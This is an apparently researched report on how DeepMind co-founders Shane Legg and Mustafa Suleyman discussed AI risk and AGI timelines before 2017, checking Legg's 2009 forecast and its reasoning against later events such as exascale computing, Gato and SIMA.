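# What Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman said about AI risk and ethics before 2017, and how it compares with their later work

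## Who are Legg and Suleyman, and what record of their early views survives?

Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company, with Demis Hassabis in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. Legg, a mathematician and computer scientist from New Zealand, is now chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do the wide range of cognitive tasks that people do. Suleyman worked in counselling, city politics and mediation before moving into AI. He later co-founded a second company, Inflection AI, and became chief executive of Microsoft AI in March 2024, according to his TED speaker page.

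Legg and Suleyman both talked about the risks and ethics of AI before 2017, but at different times and in different roles. As a young researcher, Legg expected machines to reach human level in the 2020s, and he did not rule out that human extinction would follow soon after. Suleyman, by then a Google executive, told a London audience in 2015 that the debate about extinction had become a distraction from more immediate questions of ethics and safety. Enough time has passed to check the forecasts against events and the promises against what the companies did, but some of the quotations in circulation are unreliable.

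### Legg before DeepMind

Legg told the New Zealand press that he has been programming since he was nine (*Google DeepMind founder and leader in artificial intelligence returns to Hamilton*). He studied at the University of Waikato from 1993 to 1996 and then in Auckland. According to a biography posted with the notice of one of his talks (estropico, 2009), he trained in mathematics and then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies. During those years he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and settled on a date for human-level AI. He later told TIME that he took the date seriously enough to go back to university. In 2003 he began a doctorate at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research, near Lugano in Switzerland.

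His supervisor there was Marcus Hutter, who originated AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI combines a general method of prediction, which Ray Solomonoff found in the 1960s, with sequential decision theory. Solomonoff's method provably learns quickly to predict any sequence with a computable probability distribution, but it doesn't act on what it observes. Hutter added decision theory so that the agent also acts, and its actions change what it observes next. AIXI learns to behave optimally in any environment where a general agent can, but it needs infinite computing power, so nobody can build it.

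In *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), Legg used the AIXI model to study very intelligent machines in theory. He used it to define a measure of machine intelligence, then asked how closely a real algorithm could approach the ideal. The Università della Svizzera italiana's notice of his thesis defence, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), reports that no simple algorithm can be extremely powerful, and that powerful complex algorithms exist but nobody can prove that any particular algorithm is one of them. In the last chapter, Legg asked whether building intelligent machines was a good idea.

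Legg's thesis won him a $10,000 prize, and he moved to the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London as a postdoctoral researcher. He read widely there on how the brain learns from reward, looking for hints for designing AGI. He also met Hassabis there in 2009.

### Suleyman, and the company

Suleyman came to AI by a different route from Legg. The Berggruen Institute's *Mustafa Suleyman*, a short biography from his years at Google, says he left Oxford University at 19 to help set up a telephone counselling service, which became one of the largest mental health support services of its kind in Britain. Biographies like this usually come from their subjects, so the claim about its size deserves some caution. He then worked as a policy officer for Ken Livingstone, the Mayor of London, and helped start Reos Partners, a consultancy that brings together groups with competing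 stakes in a hard problem. His clients included the United Nations, the Dutch government and the conservation charity WWF. He later traced his interest in AI to that period. *Google Artificial Intelligence Guru Says A.I. Won't Kill Jobs* (Vanian, 2016) reports that he told a conference that policy researchers on climate change had more information than they could cope with, and that he and his colleagues had created DeepMind for problems of that sort.

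Legg and Suleyman were connected through Hassabis, who was Legg's colleague at University College London and Suleyman's childhood friend. The three set out to develop AGI and then use it on humanity's problems. In 2010 this was awkward to say in public. In *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson describes Hassabis on a conference stage beside San Francisco Bay that August, hesitating before he said "AGI". Legg, as chief scientist, regularly raised the subject with job applicants to see how they reacted, and told TIME that many had thought it "completely bonkers".

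Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The Berggruen Institute puts the price at $650 million, while *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic*, a Wall Street Journal report by Mizroch, puts it at about $400 million. The founders' conditions for the sale included an ethics and safety board and a ban on military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's work. Suleyman then became head of applied AI, responsible for putting DeepMind's technology into Google's products. By 2015 he was also explaining DeepMind's views on risk at public events.

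### The vocabulary of the early debate

Legg came up with the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 2002 and popularised it with his former boss Ben Goertzel, although TIME credits the physicist Mark Gubrud with an earlier use in 1997. Legg's early texts usually speak of "human level" AI or AGI. He conceded in 2011 that "human level" was vague, since any machine will be better than people at some things and worse at others. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes the two levels he has since distinguished. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including devising a new scientific theory. To compare his early forecasts with his later ones, a reader has to decide which level the early ones referred to.

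Superintelligence, further along the same scale, is a machine far more capable than people across most cognitive tasks. Legg argued in his thesis that nothing in physics forbids it, mostly by comparing the size and speed of brains and computers. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of 2008 could draw 10 megawatts. The brain's nerve fibres are about a micrometre wide and carry signals at up to 75 metres a second, firing a few hundred times a second at most. A wire on a microchip of that time was some 20 times thinner and carried signals about 4 million times faster. Legg allowed that the comparison between nerve and wire was open to dispute, and that designing such a machine might be beyond human ability. He concluded only that the human brain is unlikely to be the most intelligent machine possible.

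An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced many readers to the idea that AI could pose such a risk with his book *Superintelligence*. The Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2016) reported that runaway superintelligence topped his institute's list of threats.

Legg was writing before that book appeared, when a much smaller circle of people discussed the subject. At its centre was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a research organisation. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) described its mission as reducing the risks from AI that far exceeds human abilities. The institute promoted Friendly AI, a programme of designing AI whose goals are reliably good for people, if possible with proof. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) explains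 that supporters hoped for a safety framework that all AI research would eventually have to adopt. The programme's best-known advocate was Eliezer Yudkowsky. By the time *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) was published, the organisation had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), its present name. Legg had ties to this circle. His thesis won the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize, but he also criticised the institute's strategy on his blog.

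### What survives, and how far to trust it

Most of the surviving record of Legg's views before DeepMind is in his own words. Besides his thesis, he wrote a blog, where he reviewed his predictions at the end of each year. The most important entry, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, contains his fullest early forecast and is available as an archived copy with his replies to readers. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009), a blog post from the same month, repeats the same dates and so provides an outside check. Legg's written answers to a 2011 e-mail questionnaire about risks from AI also survive. Despres's *Interview with Shane Legg* is undated, but Legg refers in it to his thesis and calls the 2010s "the next decade", which suggests 2008 or 2009.

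Wood's account is the convenient source for Legg's talk of 31 October 2009, but it mixes the content of the slides with Wood's own alarm. Legg called his closing slide "the Halloween Scenario", and Wood added the word "nightmare".

Suleyman's record is weaker because his views reached the public mainly through journalists who chose a few sentences from a talk, and such reports can mislead. Mizroch's report of the 2015 event opens by saying that Google's researchers call it "preposterous" to say that AI will destroy us all. In the full quotation further down, Suleyman uses the word to describe spending time now on consciousness and robot rights. The same report credits him with the remark that the public story of AI had turned from a lament over failure into a lament over success. *General Purpose Learning Machines* (Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, 2015) had used almost the same words and attributed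 them to the computer scientist Peter Norvig. Suleyman may have named Norvig on stage and the report may have dropped the attribution, but this can't be checked without a recording.

Extra copies don't help much either. Business Insider's *Google* adds that Suleyman showed slides of impending natural disasters during the talk, but it takes the central passage on existential risk from the Wall Street Journal. A short Android Authority report from late 2016 calls him DeepMind's chief executive, a post he never held. His San Francisco appearance in October 2016 is better documented. O'Reilly's *A conversation with Google DeepMind cofounder Mustafa Suleyman* (2016) advertises a full recording of what is very probably the same session that Vanian reported, so a reader could check the wording.

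An online tracker of AGI predictions, Boys Who Cried AI's *Shane Legg*, cites the 2011 interview for a sentence in which Legg says human-level AI "will be passed in the mid 2020s" and puts "significant mass" on the years around 2018, but the interview contains no such sentence. The quotation's first words closely resemble a line in the Despres interview, and its estimate of 2025 matches the blog. In 2011 Legg gave human-level AI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, so the quotation overstates his estimate for that period. The tracker lists 2018 as his predicted date and marks the prediction as failed.

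The main early statements are these.

| Date | Speaker | Occasion | Kind of source | Where to read it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | Legg | Doctoral thesis, last chapter | Own text | University repository: Legg |
| Undated, probably 2008–09 | Legg | Questions from Jonathan Despres | Interview | Fan-run wiki: Despres |
| 2009 | Legg | Blog post on funding safe AGI | Own text | Extract in a later forum post |
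| 31 October 2009 | Legg | Talk at Birkbeck College, London | Blogger's report of the slides | Archived blog: Wood |
| December 2009 | Legg | Yearly review of predictions | Own text | Archived blog: *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* |
| 2011 | Legg | Questionnaire on risks from AI | Written interview | The web forum that first published it |
| 31 December 2011 | Legg | Yearly review of predictions | Own text | Extract in a later forum post |
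| 2015 | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman | Essay for the website Edge | Own text, jointly signed | Edge: Hassabis and colleagues |
| 5 June 2015 | Suleyman | Talk at a machine learning event, London | Press report | Repost of the Wall Street Journal: Mizroch |
| 10 October 2016 | Suleyman | O'Reilly conference, San Francisco | Press report; recording | Fortune: Vanian; recording: O'Reilly |
| December 2016 | Suleyman | Disrupt London conference | Press report | Android Authority |

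The day of the 2015 talk is inferred. Mizroch wrote that Suleyman had spoken "last Friday", and a blogger's extract, also headed *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic* (2015), is dated Monday 8 June.

Legg's solo statements in the table end in 2011, and Suleyman's begin in 2015. Between those dates, Google bought DeepMind and AI became front-page news. Legg was writing as a researcher with a personal blog, while Suleyman was speaking as an executive of a very large corporation. Some of the contrast between them must come from these different circumstances. The joint essay is the only text both men signed, and it is too short and diplomatic to show how much of the contrast comes from their circumstances and how much from their views.

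### Forecasts, risk judgements and undertakings

The early statements also differ in kind. Some are forecasts, such as Legg's in December 2009 that 2025 was the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI. Others are judgements about risk, such as his answer in 2011 that the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". A few are commitments by the speaker or a company. Asked in 2015 about Google's undisclosed ethics board, Suleyman replied, "We will make it public in due course."

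Forecasts, risk judgements and undertakings call for different tests. Events can prove a forecast wrong, but that does not imply bad faith. A person may revise a risk judgement for good or poor reasons, so the test is whether the reasons hold up. Only an undertaking can be broken, and nearly all of those in the record are Suleyman's, because he was speaking for a company that could make them. Legg expressed only a hope when he told Despres that he would like to contribute to AI safety but was "not expecting much".

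Some remarks are hard to classify. Vanian reports that in October 2016 Suleyman said Google always keeps "a human in the loop" of its AI systems. Taken literally, this describes Google's practice at the time, though many in the audience may have heard it as a promise. It is fairer to test the remark against what Google was doing in 2016 than to treat it as a pledge about every system the company would build later.

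## When did Legg expect human-level AI, and how did he reach the date?

Legg expected a machine of roughly human-level intelligence in the second half of the 2020s. In his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he named 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as his expected value, the average of the possible dates weighted by the probability he gave each one. He put 90% of the probability between 2018 and 2036. A reader forwarded the post to a mailing list within about a day, and that copy gives its date as 7 December 2009. The copy matches the archived page except that it lacks the last sentence, about David McFadzean's graph of the prediction, so Legg probably added it later.

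Legg had presented much of the argument five weeks earlier, in his talk at Birkbeck College. According to Wood, Legg assumed that in the early 2020s desktop computers would run at a petaflop (10^15 operations a second). Researchers would have powerful algorithms to explain and replicate deep belief networks, a kind of layered neural network, and would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Groups with promising results would then get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops. In the December post, Legg argued for similar developments in more detail and gave dates for human-level AI.

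### Computing power

Legg started with a graph of the world's fastest computers over the previous 50 years. It showed their speed in FLOPS (floating-point operations per second) on LINPACK, a benchmark that times how quickly a machine solves systems of linear equations. The first two points after 2010 were machines already under construction. The last, more speculative point was an exaflop machine (10^18 FLOPS) in 2019. IBM was discussing how to build it from the technology of a 20-petaflop machine due in little more than a year. Reaching an exaflop would require a fifty-fold increase in about eight years, or a doubling roughly every 17 months. Legg thought the target was fairly mainstream among people who followed supercomputers, but he marked the point in grey because it was so far off.

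He then predicted that the fastest computers would reach about 10^18 FLOPS by 2020 and, even if growth slowed a little, 10^20 before 2030. He was confident partly because people had told him in 1990, and again in 2000, that exponential growth couldn't last another decade, and they had been wrong both times. He was more careful about Kurzweil's claim that growth was double exponential, meaning that the rate of growth itself keeps rising. He thought his new graph gave some support for the claim, but he didn't expect it to stay true for much longer.

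From this, Legg concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore". That conclusion depends on an estimate of how much computing a human-level mind requires, which the post doesn't give. Tyler, in *How long before superintelligence?*, describes how such estimates are usually made. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared cells in the retina with electronic circuits that do a similar job, then scaled the result up to the whole brain. Other teams got broadly comparable figures from the auditory cortex and the cerebellum. On those figures, supercomputers would match the brain around 2010 and desktop machines around 2020. Legg may well have had such estimates in mind, and they would support his conclusion.

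Some readers of the post doubted it. One suggested that the brain might solve certain problems by letting proteins settle into low-energy shapes, in which case a computer would need a few more orders of magnitude of power to match it. Legg replied that quantum coherence can't survive in a warm, wet brain. That answers the claim that the brain is a quantum computer, which he had already dismissed in the post. But proteins can settle into shape without quantum computing, so his reply didn't address the reader's suggestion.

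Another reader pointed out that the brain runs on 30 watts and asked whether computer hardware was on the wrong path. Legg replied that the energy a processor uses rises with the square of its clock speed, so a designer can cut the speed by a factor of 10 and use 100 times as many cores for the same energy. That gives about ten times the performance on problems that split into many small parts. Graphics chips were already moving in this direction, though Legg admitted that they were still many orders of magnitude away from the brain. He also mentioned a paper in which graphics cards sped up the training of large deep belief networks about a hundredfold.

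If hardware wasn't the obstacle, the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. Faster computers would help, because researchers could test more ideas and use less efficient algorithms. But hardware trends can't show when someone will have the right idea. Tyler makes the same point when he treats hardware estimates as only a lower bound on the date.

### What Legg took from neuroscience

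Legg looked to the brain for the algorithms. After a year among the neuroscientists at the Gatsby Unit, he thought it looked like "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". He made a similar case in an Oxford Martin School seminar, *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?*. The seminar's abstract is more modest than the blog post. It acknowledges that much about the brain is still a mystery and claims only that what researchers know of its architecture provides "useful design insights".

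The best-understood part was reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards which actions to take. The brain seems to use a form of temporal difference learning, in which the learner predicts future reward and corrects that prediction when the reward it then receives plus its next prediction is higher or lower than expected. Experiments gave conflicting evidence about which of three known versions the brain uses, and Legg expected the answer to become clearer in a year or so.

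In the comments, he explained why this mattered for designing an AGI. The brain is generally intelligent and relies on reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning can be an important part of a design that works, although many people had told him it had nothing to do with general intelligence. He drew similar lessons from findings that the brain switches between planning ahead with an internal model of the world and repeating what has worked before, and that it gives itself internal rewards for cues that carry information. With each such hint, Legg wrote, the space in which a working design is known to exist "contracts exponentially".

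The first half of this argument is sound, since a working brain does prove that a working design exists. The second half depends on how large the space of designs was to begin with. Tyler considers Kurzweil's claim that the brain's design would fit on a CD-ROM, and replies that even then, checking every design of that size would take far longer than the history of the universe. Nobody proposes to check them all, but a space that large can shrink exponentially for a long time and still leave too many candidates to check. Legg didn't estimate how many hints a designer would need or how much each one would rule out.

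He also relied on expert opinion. When he asked leading researchers whether they would understand reinforcement learning in the brain within ten years, they told him they already had a pretty good idea of how it worked. According to Wood, Legg's slides attributed the fast progress partly to new genetically modified mice, which let researchers switch parts of the brain's reward system on and off to see what each part did. These experts were well placed to judge their own subject, but their answers don't show how much it would contribute to an AGI. One reader of the post, who had read a fair number of neuroscience papers that year, had found nothing in them that was distinctly relevant to AGI. Foresight Institute's *Is the brain a reasonable AGI design*, a blog response to the post, also discussed this part of the argument.

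### The cortex

Legg called the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, "the really tough nut to crack". It handles most of perception, language and abstract thought. He wasn't sure whether researchers were making much real progress on it. He expected them to have detailed wiring diagrams soon, but thought these wouldn't explain much by themselves. Watching the cortex at work would be more useful, but the methods for doing so were limited, and even with better ones, researchers would still have to interpret what they saw. He therefore expected neuroscientists working on the cortex to be of little use to AGI for at least the next five years.

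Legg proposed to get around the problem by using machine learning in place of the cortex. He guessed that within ten years, the field would produce "sufficiently powerful hierarchical temporal generative models" to fill the cortex's role. A generative model learns the structure of its data well enough to produce similar data. "Hierarchical" means it builds abstract features out of simpler ones, and "temporal" means it handles sequences over time. Legg named several lines of research that might lead to such models, including deep belief networks and slow feature analysis, which picks out the features of a signal that change most slowly. The finished system would combine such a model with reinforcement learning based on the brain's.

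The rest of the forecast depends on this step, which has the least evidence behind it. Legg had 50 years of data on supercomputers and the opinions of specialists on reinforcement learning. For the replacement cortex, he had what he called a guess, and he planned to spend most of the next year looking into it.

### Where the date came from

The post moves straight from these components to the date. If all of Legg's expectations had come true on time, by about 2020 there would have been an exaflop computer, a good account of reward learning and a machine substitute for the cortex. That would have left about five years to combine them into a working AGI by 2025. The timetable is at least coherent, but Legg never estimated how long the combining would take, and he told a reader in the comments that there were "still some serious mountains to be climbed" in the technical details of key parts.

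Legg didn't originally work the date out from these components. In the post, he called it his prediction "for the last 10 years", and at the end of 2010 he said more exactly that he had held it since 1999. In a 2023 podcast interview with Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he recalled forming his beliefs "around 2001", after reading Kurzweil's book. The book came out in 1999, so either year is possible, and a two-year gap is an ordinary slip of memory. The only evidence that he held the date before about 2008 is his own later account.

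The reasoning he gave in 2023 is also different. He told Patel that he had come to accept Kurzweil's forecasts that computing power and the world's stock of data would both keep growing exponentially for decades. This growth would make algorithms that could use more computing and data more valuable, so he expected people to look for and find them. Better algorithms would then raise the value of computing and data, and attract more investment in both. He projected that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on much more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. He thought that "big things would start to happen" then and would eventually lead to AGI.

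The 2009 post doesn't mention the growth of data, which is half of that account. Legg may simply have been using his yearly review to report what was new to him, which in 2009 was neuroscience. Or he may have remembered his old reasoning in a form that suited the large language models of 2023, which do learn from more text than anyone could read. The surviving texts don't show which explanation is right. Either way, Legg had chosen his date before he had most of the evidence the post gives for it. He met "far more neuroscience than ever before" in 2009, but his estimate of the most likely year stayed where it had been for a decade. He could fairly say that the new evidence agreed with the old estimate, but someone who has believed in a date for ten years is also likely to notice evidence that fits it.

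Legg added that when human-level AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it. He may turn out to be right, but this claim makes his forecast harder to test, because disagreement in 2025 about whether AGI existed would also be consistent with it.

### Shulman's objection

Carl Shulman, who researches the risks of AI, wrote the first comment under the post. He accepted that Legg might have reasons for expecting AGI around 2025 but questioned Legg's confidence. Shulman doubted that people as able as Legg, with similar knowledge of AI and neuroscience, would make such closely grouped predictions. If they wouldn't, he argued, Legg needed a good explanation of why they disagreed to justify putting 90% probability on an 18-year window.

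Legg replied that he knew few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about its use for AGI and thought about the exponential growth of computing. The very few he had asked gave roughly similar estimates. He conceded there was probably selection bias, both in whom he asked and in who bothered to study all these subjects.

Shulman then said that Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, who had strong expertise in both AI and neuroscience, disagreed, especially with the 90%. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered. He added that Tenenbaum approached the question from cognitive science, which Legg thought unlikely to help much with building AGI. When Shulman asked what he had against the field, Legg admitted that he hadn't had much exposure to it. The papers people had sent him seemed "shaky and speculative", almost like philosophy, and he thought the solid answers were coming from machine learning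 and neuroscience.

This doesn't answer the objection. One of Legg's conditions for being a relevant expert was an interest in the singularity and the growth of computing power, and people with that interest are more likely to expect AGI soon, so their agreement with him is weak evidence. He acknowledged the bias but didn't widen his range to allow for it. His case against Tenenbaum also mixes up two questions. Even if cognitive science never helps anyone build an AGI, people who study human thought in detail may have a better idea of how much there is to build.

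Later evidence supports Shulman on the spread of opinion. AI Impacts (2018) summarises a survey of 60 people at AGI-11, a conference for researchers who took AGI seriously. Nearly half of them expected AGI before 2030, while Legg's numbers imply a probability of about 68% by then. A share of a group isn't the same as one person's probability, but the figures suggest that Legg's forecast was early even among these researchers. Machine learning specialists also disagreed with each other, so the divide wasn't just between Legg's fields and cognitive science. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (2016) describes Andrew Ng's predictions as very pessimistic, Geoffrey Hinton's as more moderate and Legg's as optimistic.

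Tim Tyler commented that his own October 2008 estimate agreed with Legg's "to the year", but Tyler's was for superintelligence, which he expected soon after human-level AI, rather than for human-level AI itself. His curve peaks around 2025. He thought that reverse-engineering the brain might take until well into the second half of the century, and he preferred to extrapolate from tests of machine performance such as the board game go. Because the two men used different methods to date different events, their agreement on the year adds little support to either estimate.

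### The shape of the curve

In his review at the end of 2010, Legg described the forecast as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode, or most likely date, of 2025. A log-normal curve rises steeply to its mode and falls away slowly, so it allows for long delays, and those late dates pull the mean past the mode. Legg had noticed this effect in 2009. He wrote that he hadn't become more pessimistic, but that when he quantified his beliefs, he found that the probability he gave to the 2030s raised the average.

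The mode, the mean and a starting year are enough to reconstruct the whole curve. Legg didn't publish a starting year, so the figures that follow are this report's own calculation and assume 2010. That puts the mode 15 years from the start and the mean 18.

If the logarithm of the waiting time has mean μ and variance σ², then:

- mode = e^(μ − σ²) = 15
- median = e^μ
- mean = e^(μ + σ²/2) = 18

Dividing the mean by the mode gives e^(1.5σ²) = 1.2, so σ² = ln(1.2)/1.5, or about 0.12. The median is then 15 × e^0.12, or about 17 years, which falls just before 2027. The start of 2025 is the most likely date for AGI on this curve, but the chance of AGI by then is only about 36%. By the start of 2028 it is about 57%. The chance that AGI arrives between 2030 and 2040, the decade Legg blamed for the late average, is about 27%.

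Legg's 90% region, 2018 to 2036, is close to the shortest stretch that contains 90% of the probability, which runs from 2018 to 2037. The other common kind of 90% region leaves out 5% at each end, and here would run from mid-2019 to 2040. Legg's region therefore left roughly a one in ten chance that AGI would come after 2036, and almost no chance that it would come before 2018.

Counting from 2000 instead of 2010 leaves the median at about 2027 but widens the shortest 90% region to about 2016 to 2040, a worse match for the one Legg gave. So 2010 is a reasonable guess at the starting year he used, and his published numbers are consistent with one another.

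### The answers of 2011, and the move to 50%

Legg's next estimates don't fit this curve. In the 2011 e-mail questionnaire, he gave 2018, 2028 and 2050 as the years by which he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress.

| Chance that human-level AI has arrived | Year on the 2009 curve (calculated) | Legg's answer in 2011 |
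|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 2021 | 2018 |
| 50% | About 2027 | 2028 |
| 90% | 2036 or 2037 | 2050 |

The middle dates almost agree, but the last ones are more than a decade apart. The 2009 curve gives a less than 1% chance that AGI arrives after 2050, while Legg put the chance at 10% in the interview. The interview question's assumption that no catastrophe occurs can't explain the gap, since it should make late dates less likely. The interview answers also happen to lie almost exactly on a log-normal curve, also counted from 2010 but much wider than the 2009 curve, with a mode near 2022 and a mean near 2032.

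The wider range is what Shulman had been asking for, but Legg doesn't seem to have adopted his view. On 31 December 2011 Legg wrote on his blog that he was leaving his prediction unchanged, and he repeated the log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, provided that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". (He also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years.) He therefore gave two inconsistent accounts of his uncertainty in the same year, perhaps because he answered the questionnaire quickly, in round numbers. His central estimate looks much firmer than the ends of his range, and anyone who quotes his 90% figures should say which set they come from.

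The meaning of 2028 also changed. In 2009 it was the mean of Legg's distribution, and he first attached a 50% chance to it, making it the median, in the 2011 interview. Patel later read out Legg's December 2011 blog post, which gave a mean and a mode, and asked how he had made such an accurate estimate so early. Legg explained his reasoning and ended with "a 50% chance that we have AGI by 2028", and neither of them mentioned that this was a different statistic. On the 2009 curve, the mean and the median differ by about a year, or seven percentage points of probability, so the change matters little in practice.

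Press summaries reported Legg's prediction less exactly. Losey (2023), in *Shane Legg's Vision*, writes that Legg "affirms his prior prediction" of a 50% chance by 2028, which is true of the 2011 interview but not of the blog posts. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* omits the probability and says AGI will arrive in five years. The article does give the 50%, but changes the date to the end of the decade. Legg had expected people to overlook the probability. He told Patel that in 2029 someone was sure to say, "Shane, you were wrong," and that he would have to remind them that he had only said 50%.

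The Decoder reports that Legg now applies his estimate of a 50% chance by 2028 to minimal AGI, and expects full AGI three to six years later. In 2009 he wrote only "roughly human level AGI", which could mean either.

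## Has Legg's forecast held up?

Most of Legg's smaller predictions came true in some form, usually one to three years late, though several were too vague to grade with confidence. His main forecast, the date of AGI, is harder to judge. In December 2025 he said that even minimal AGI had not arrived. By that definition, it did not arrive in 2025, the year he had considered most likely, but he also gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and that date has not passed.

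### The fastest computers

Legg's easiest prediction to check is that the fastest supercomputer would reach about 10^18 FLOPS by 2020. The TOP500 project ranks supercomputers by their speed on LINPACK, the benchmark he used. Its *Highlights* (2020) lists Japan's Fugaku as the fastest that November, at 442 petaflops, or 44% of the predicted speed. Fugaku was 22 times as fast as IBM's 20-petaflop machine, but Legg's prediction required a machine 50 times as fast.

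Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed the mark in mid-2022 with 1.102 exaflops, and TOP500's *Highlights* (2022) calls it "the first true exascale machine". But insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) notes that, by many accounts, China already had two exascale systems that it hadn't submitted to the list, and that one had been running for over a year. If so, Legg may have been late by months rather than a year and a half.

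Some people already called Fugaku an exascale machine in 2020, because it reached 2 exaflops on a separate test that allows less precise, 16-bit arithmetic. Jack Dongarra, one of the TOP500's compilers, rejected the label in insideHPC's *ARM-based Fugaku Supercomputer on Summit of New Top500* (2020), since most scientific work needs 64-bit numbers. Legg's forecast was about LINPACK, so Dongarra's standard is the fair one for judging it. But neural networks run well on 16-bit numbers, so the kind of computing power Legg cared about arrived on time.

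His next forecast, 10^20 FLOPS before 2030, will almost certainly prove wrong when measured by LINPACK. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that LineShine in Shenzhen led the November 2026 list at 2.198 exaflops. All 500 machines on the list total 19.57 exaflops, about a fifth of what Legg forecast for a single machine. The top speed has only doubled since Frontier's debut, and it would have to rise about 45-fold in the next three years to reach his figure. Legg was right, though, to doubt that growth would stay double exponential for much longer.

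Much of the growth has moved to AI data centres, which the TOP500 mostly leaves out. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites an estimate by the research company Epoch AI that the two largest sites together have the computing power of about 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so the two sites have a combined theoretical peak of about 2 × 10^21, about twenty times Legg's figure. That total doesn't make his forecast correct as stated, because it is a peak rating for easier arithmetic and is spread over two sites.

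According to the same report, a hardware shortage explains the lack of new supercomputers. This seems at odds with Legg's conclusion in 2009 that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore". He may have been right that there would be enough computing power for AGI to be possible, but the algorithms that worked best improved with more of it, so companies now compete for chips. In 2023 he told Patel that algorithms, data and computing power each make the others more valuable, which fits these events better than his 2009 post does.

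### A proto-AGI by the end of 2019

On the last day of 2011, Legg predicted an impressive proto-AGI within eight years. He meant a single system with basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, nearly all of it learnt, that could also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019, researchers had rudimentary learnt versions of each ability, but no well-known system combined them. For example, DeepMind's deep Q-network learnt to play Atari games from the screen image in the mid-2010s, but it couldn't process sound or language.

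DeepMind's Gato, announced in May 2022, came much closer. It is a single transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, and it performs 604 tasks with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It plays Atari games, captions images, holds simple conversations and stacks blocks with a robot arm. Some readers of Legg's old prediction think Gato fulfilled it.

That is a little generous. Gato has learnt vision, movement and language, but it doesn't process sound. It learnt mainly by imitating recorded examples and usually needed further training to take on an unfamiliar task, so it only partly satisfies the condition about new problems. It also came nearly two and a half years late. One reader guessed that somebody could have built a qualifying system in 2019 with enough effort. That may be true, but Legg had said he expected to see such a system, not only that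 one would be possible.

Legg doesn't seem to have thought Gato had settled the matter either. When Patel brought it up in October 2023, Legg said it was "early days" for systems that combine text with images and video. He expected the next landmark to be models that were "much more fully multimodal", meaning they handle many kinds of input. Legg was therefore right about the direction in his proto-AGI forecast, but wrong about the date.

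### Learning many games

In the 2011 questionnaire, the interviewer asked Legg for a milestone after which he would expect human-level AI within five years. Legg said we would be "getting close" when a machine could learn to play a very wide range of games from raw perceptual input and transfer its understanding between them.

The deep Q-network met the first half of this by 2015. It learnt 49 Atari games from the pixels and the score, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, so nothing learnt in one game carried over to another. Gato used one set of weights for many games, but learnt them from recordings of play. The best early evidence of transfer came from SIMA, an agent that DeepMind announced in March 2024. It follows written instructions in three-dimensional video games, using the screen image, a keyboard and a mouse. DeepMind reported that a version trained on all the games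 but one did nearly as well on the missing game, on average, as a version trained only on that game. The instructions covered short tasks, such as chopping down a tree, rather than whole games.

Five years after SIMA is 2029, close to Legg's main date. This is only mild support, because he never said how many games would be enough or how much understanding had to transfer. Counting from Gato gives 2027, and someone with a stricter idea of playing a game might not have started counting in 2024.

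### The substitute for the cortex

Legg's guess about the cortex has held up well, considering how little evidence he had for it. He thought that by about 2019 machine learning would produce generative models powerful enough to do the cortex's job in an AGI. Large language models are generative models of sequences that learn abstract features in successive layers, and they were already writing passable paragraphs in 2019. The transformer replaced most of the methods he listed, such as deep belief networks and slow feature analysis. Its inventors were working on machine translation, which also bears out his view that neuroscientists studying the cortex wouldn't be much use to AGI for some years.

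In 2023 Legg compared the weights of these models to the synapses of the cortex, which change slowly, and their context window (the text a model can attend to at once) to working memory. He told Patel that the models lacked episodic memory, which lets the brain learn a specific fact quickly and retain it, as when a person hears a name and remembers it the next day. He also linked the models to the work on AIXI in his thesis, since a very good sequence predictor would solve much of the problem of building a general agent.

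Still, the prediction has no clear test, because "essentially fill the role of cortex" could be a strict standard or a loose one. Perception is part of that role, and in December 2025, six years after the deadline, Legg still considered AI weak at visual reasoning, so by his own account the substitute for cortex was incomplete. He said models could recognise a red car and a blue car but couldn't reliably work out which was bigger when one was further away, and that they struggled to count the lines meeting at a point in a diagram.

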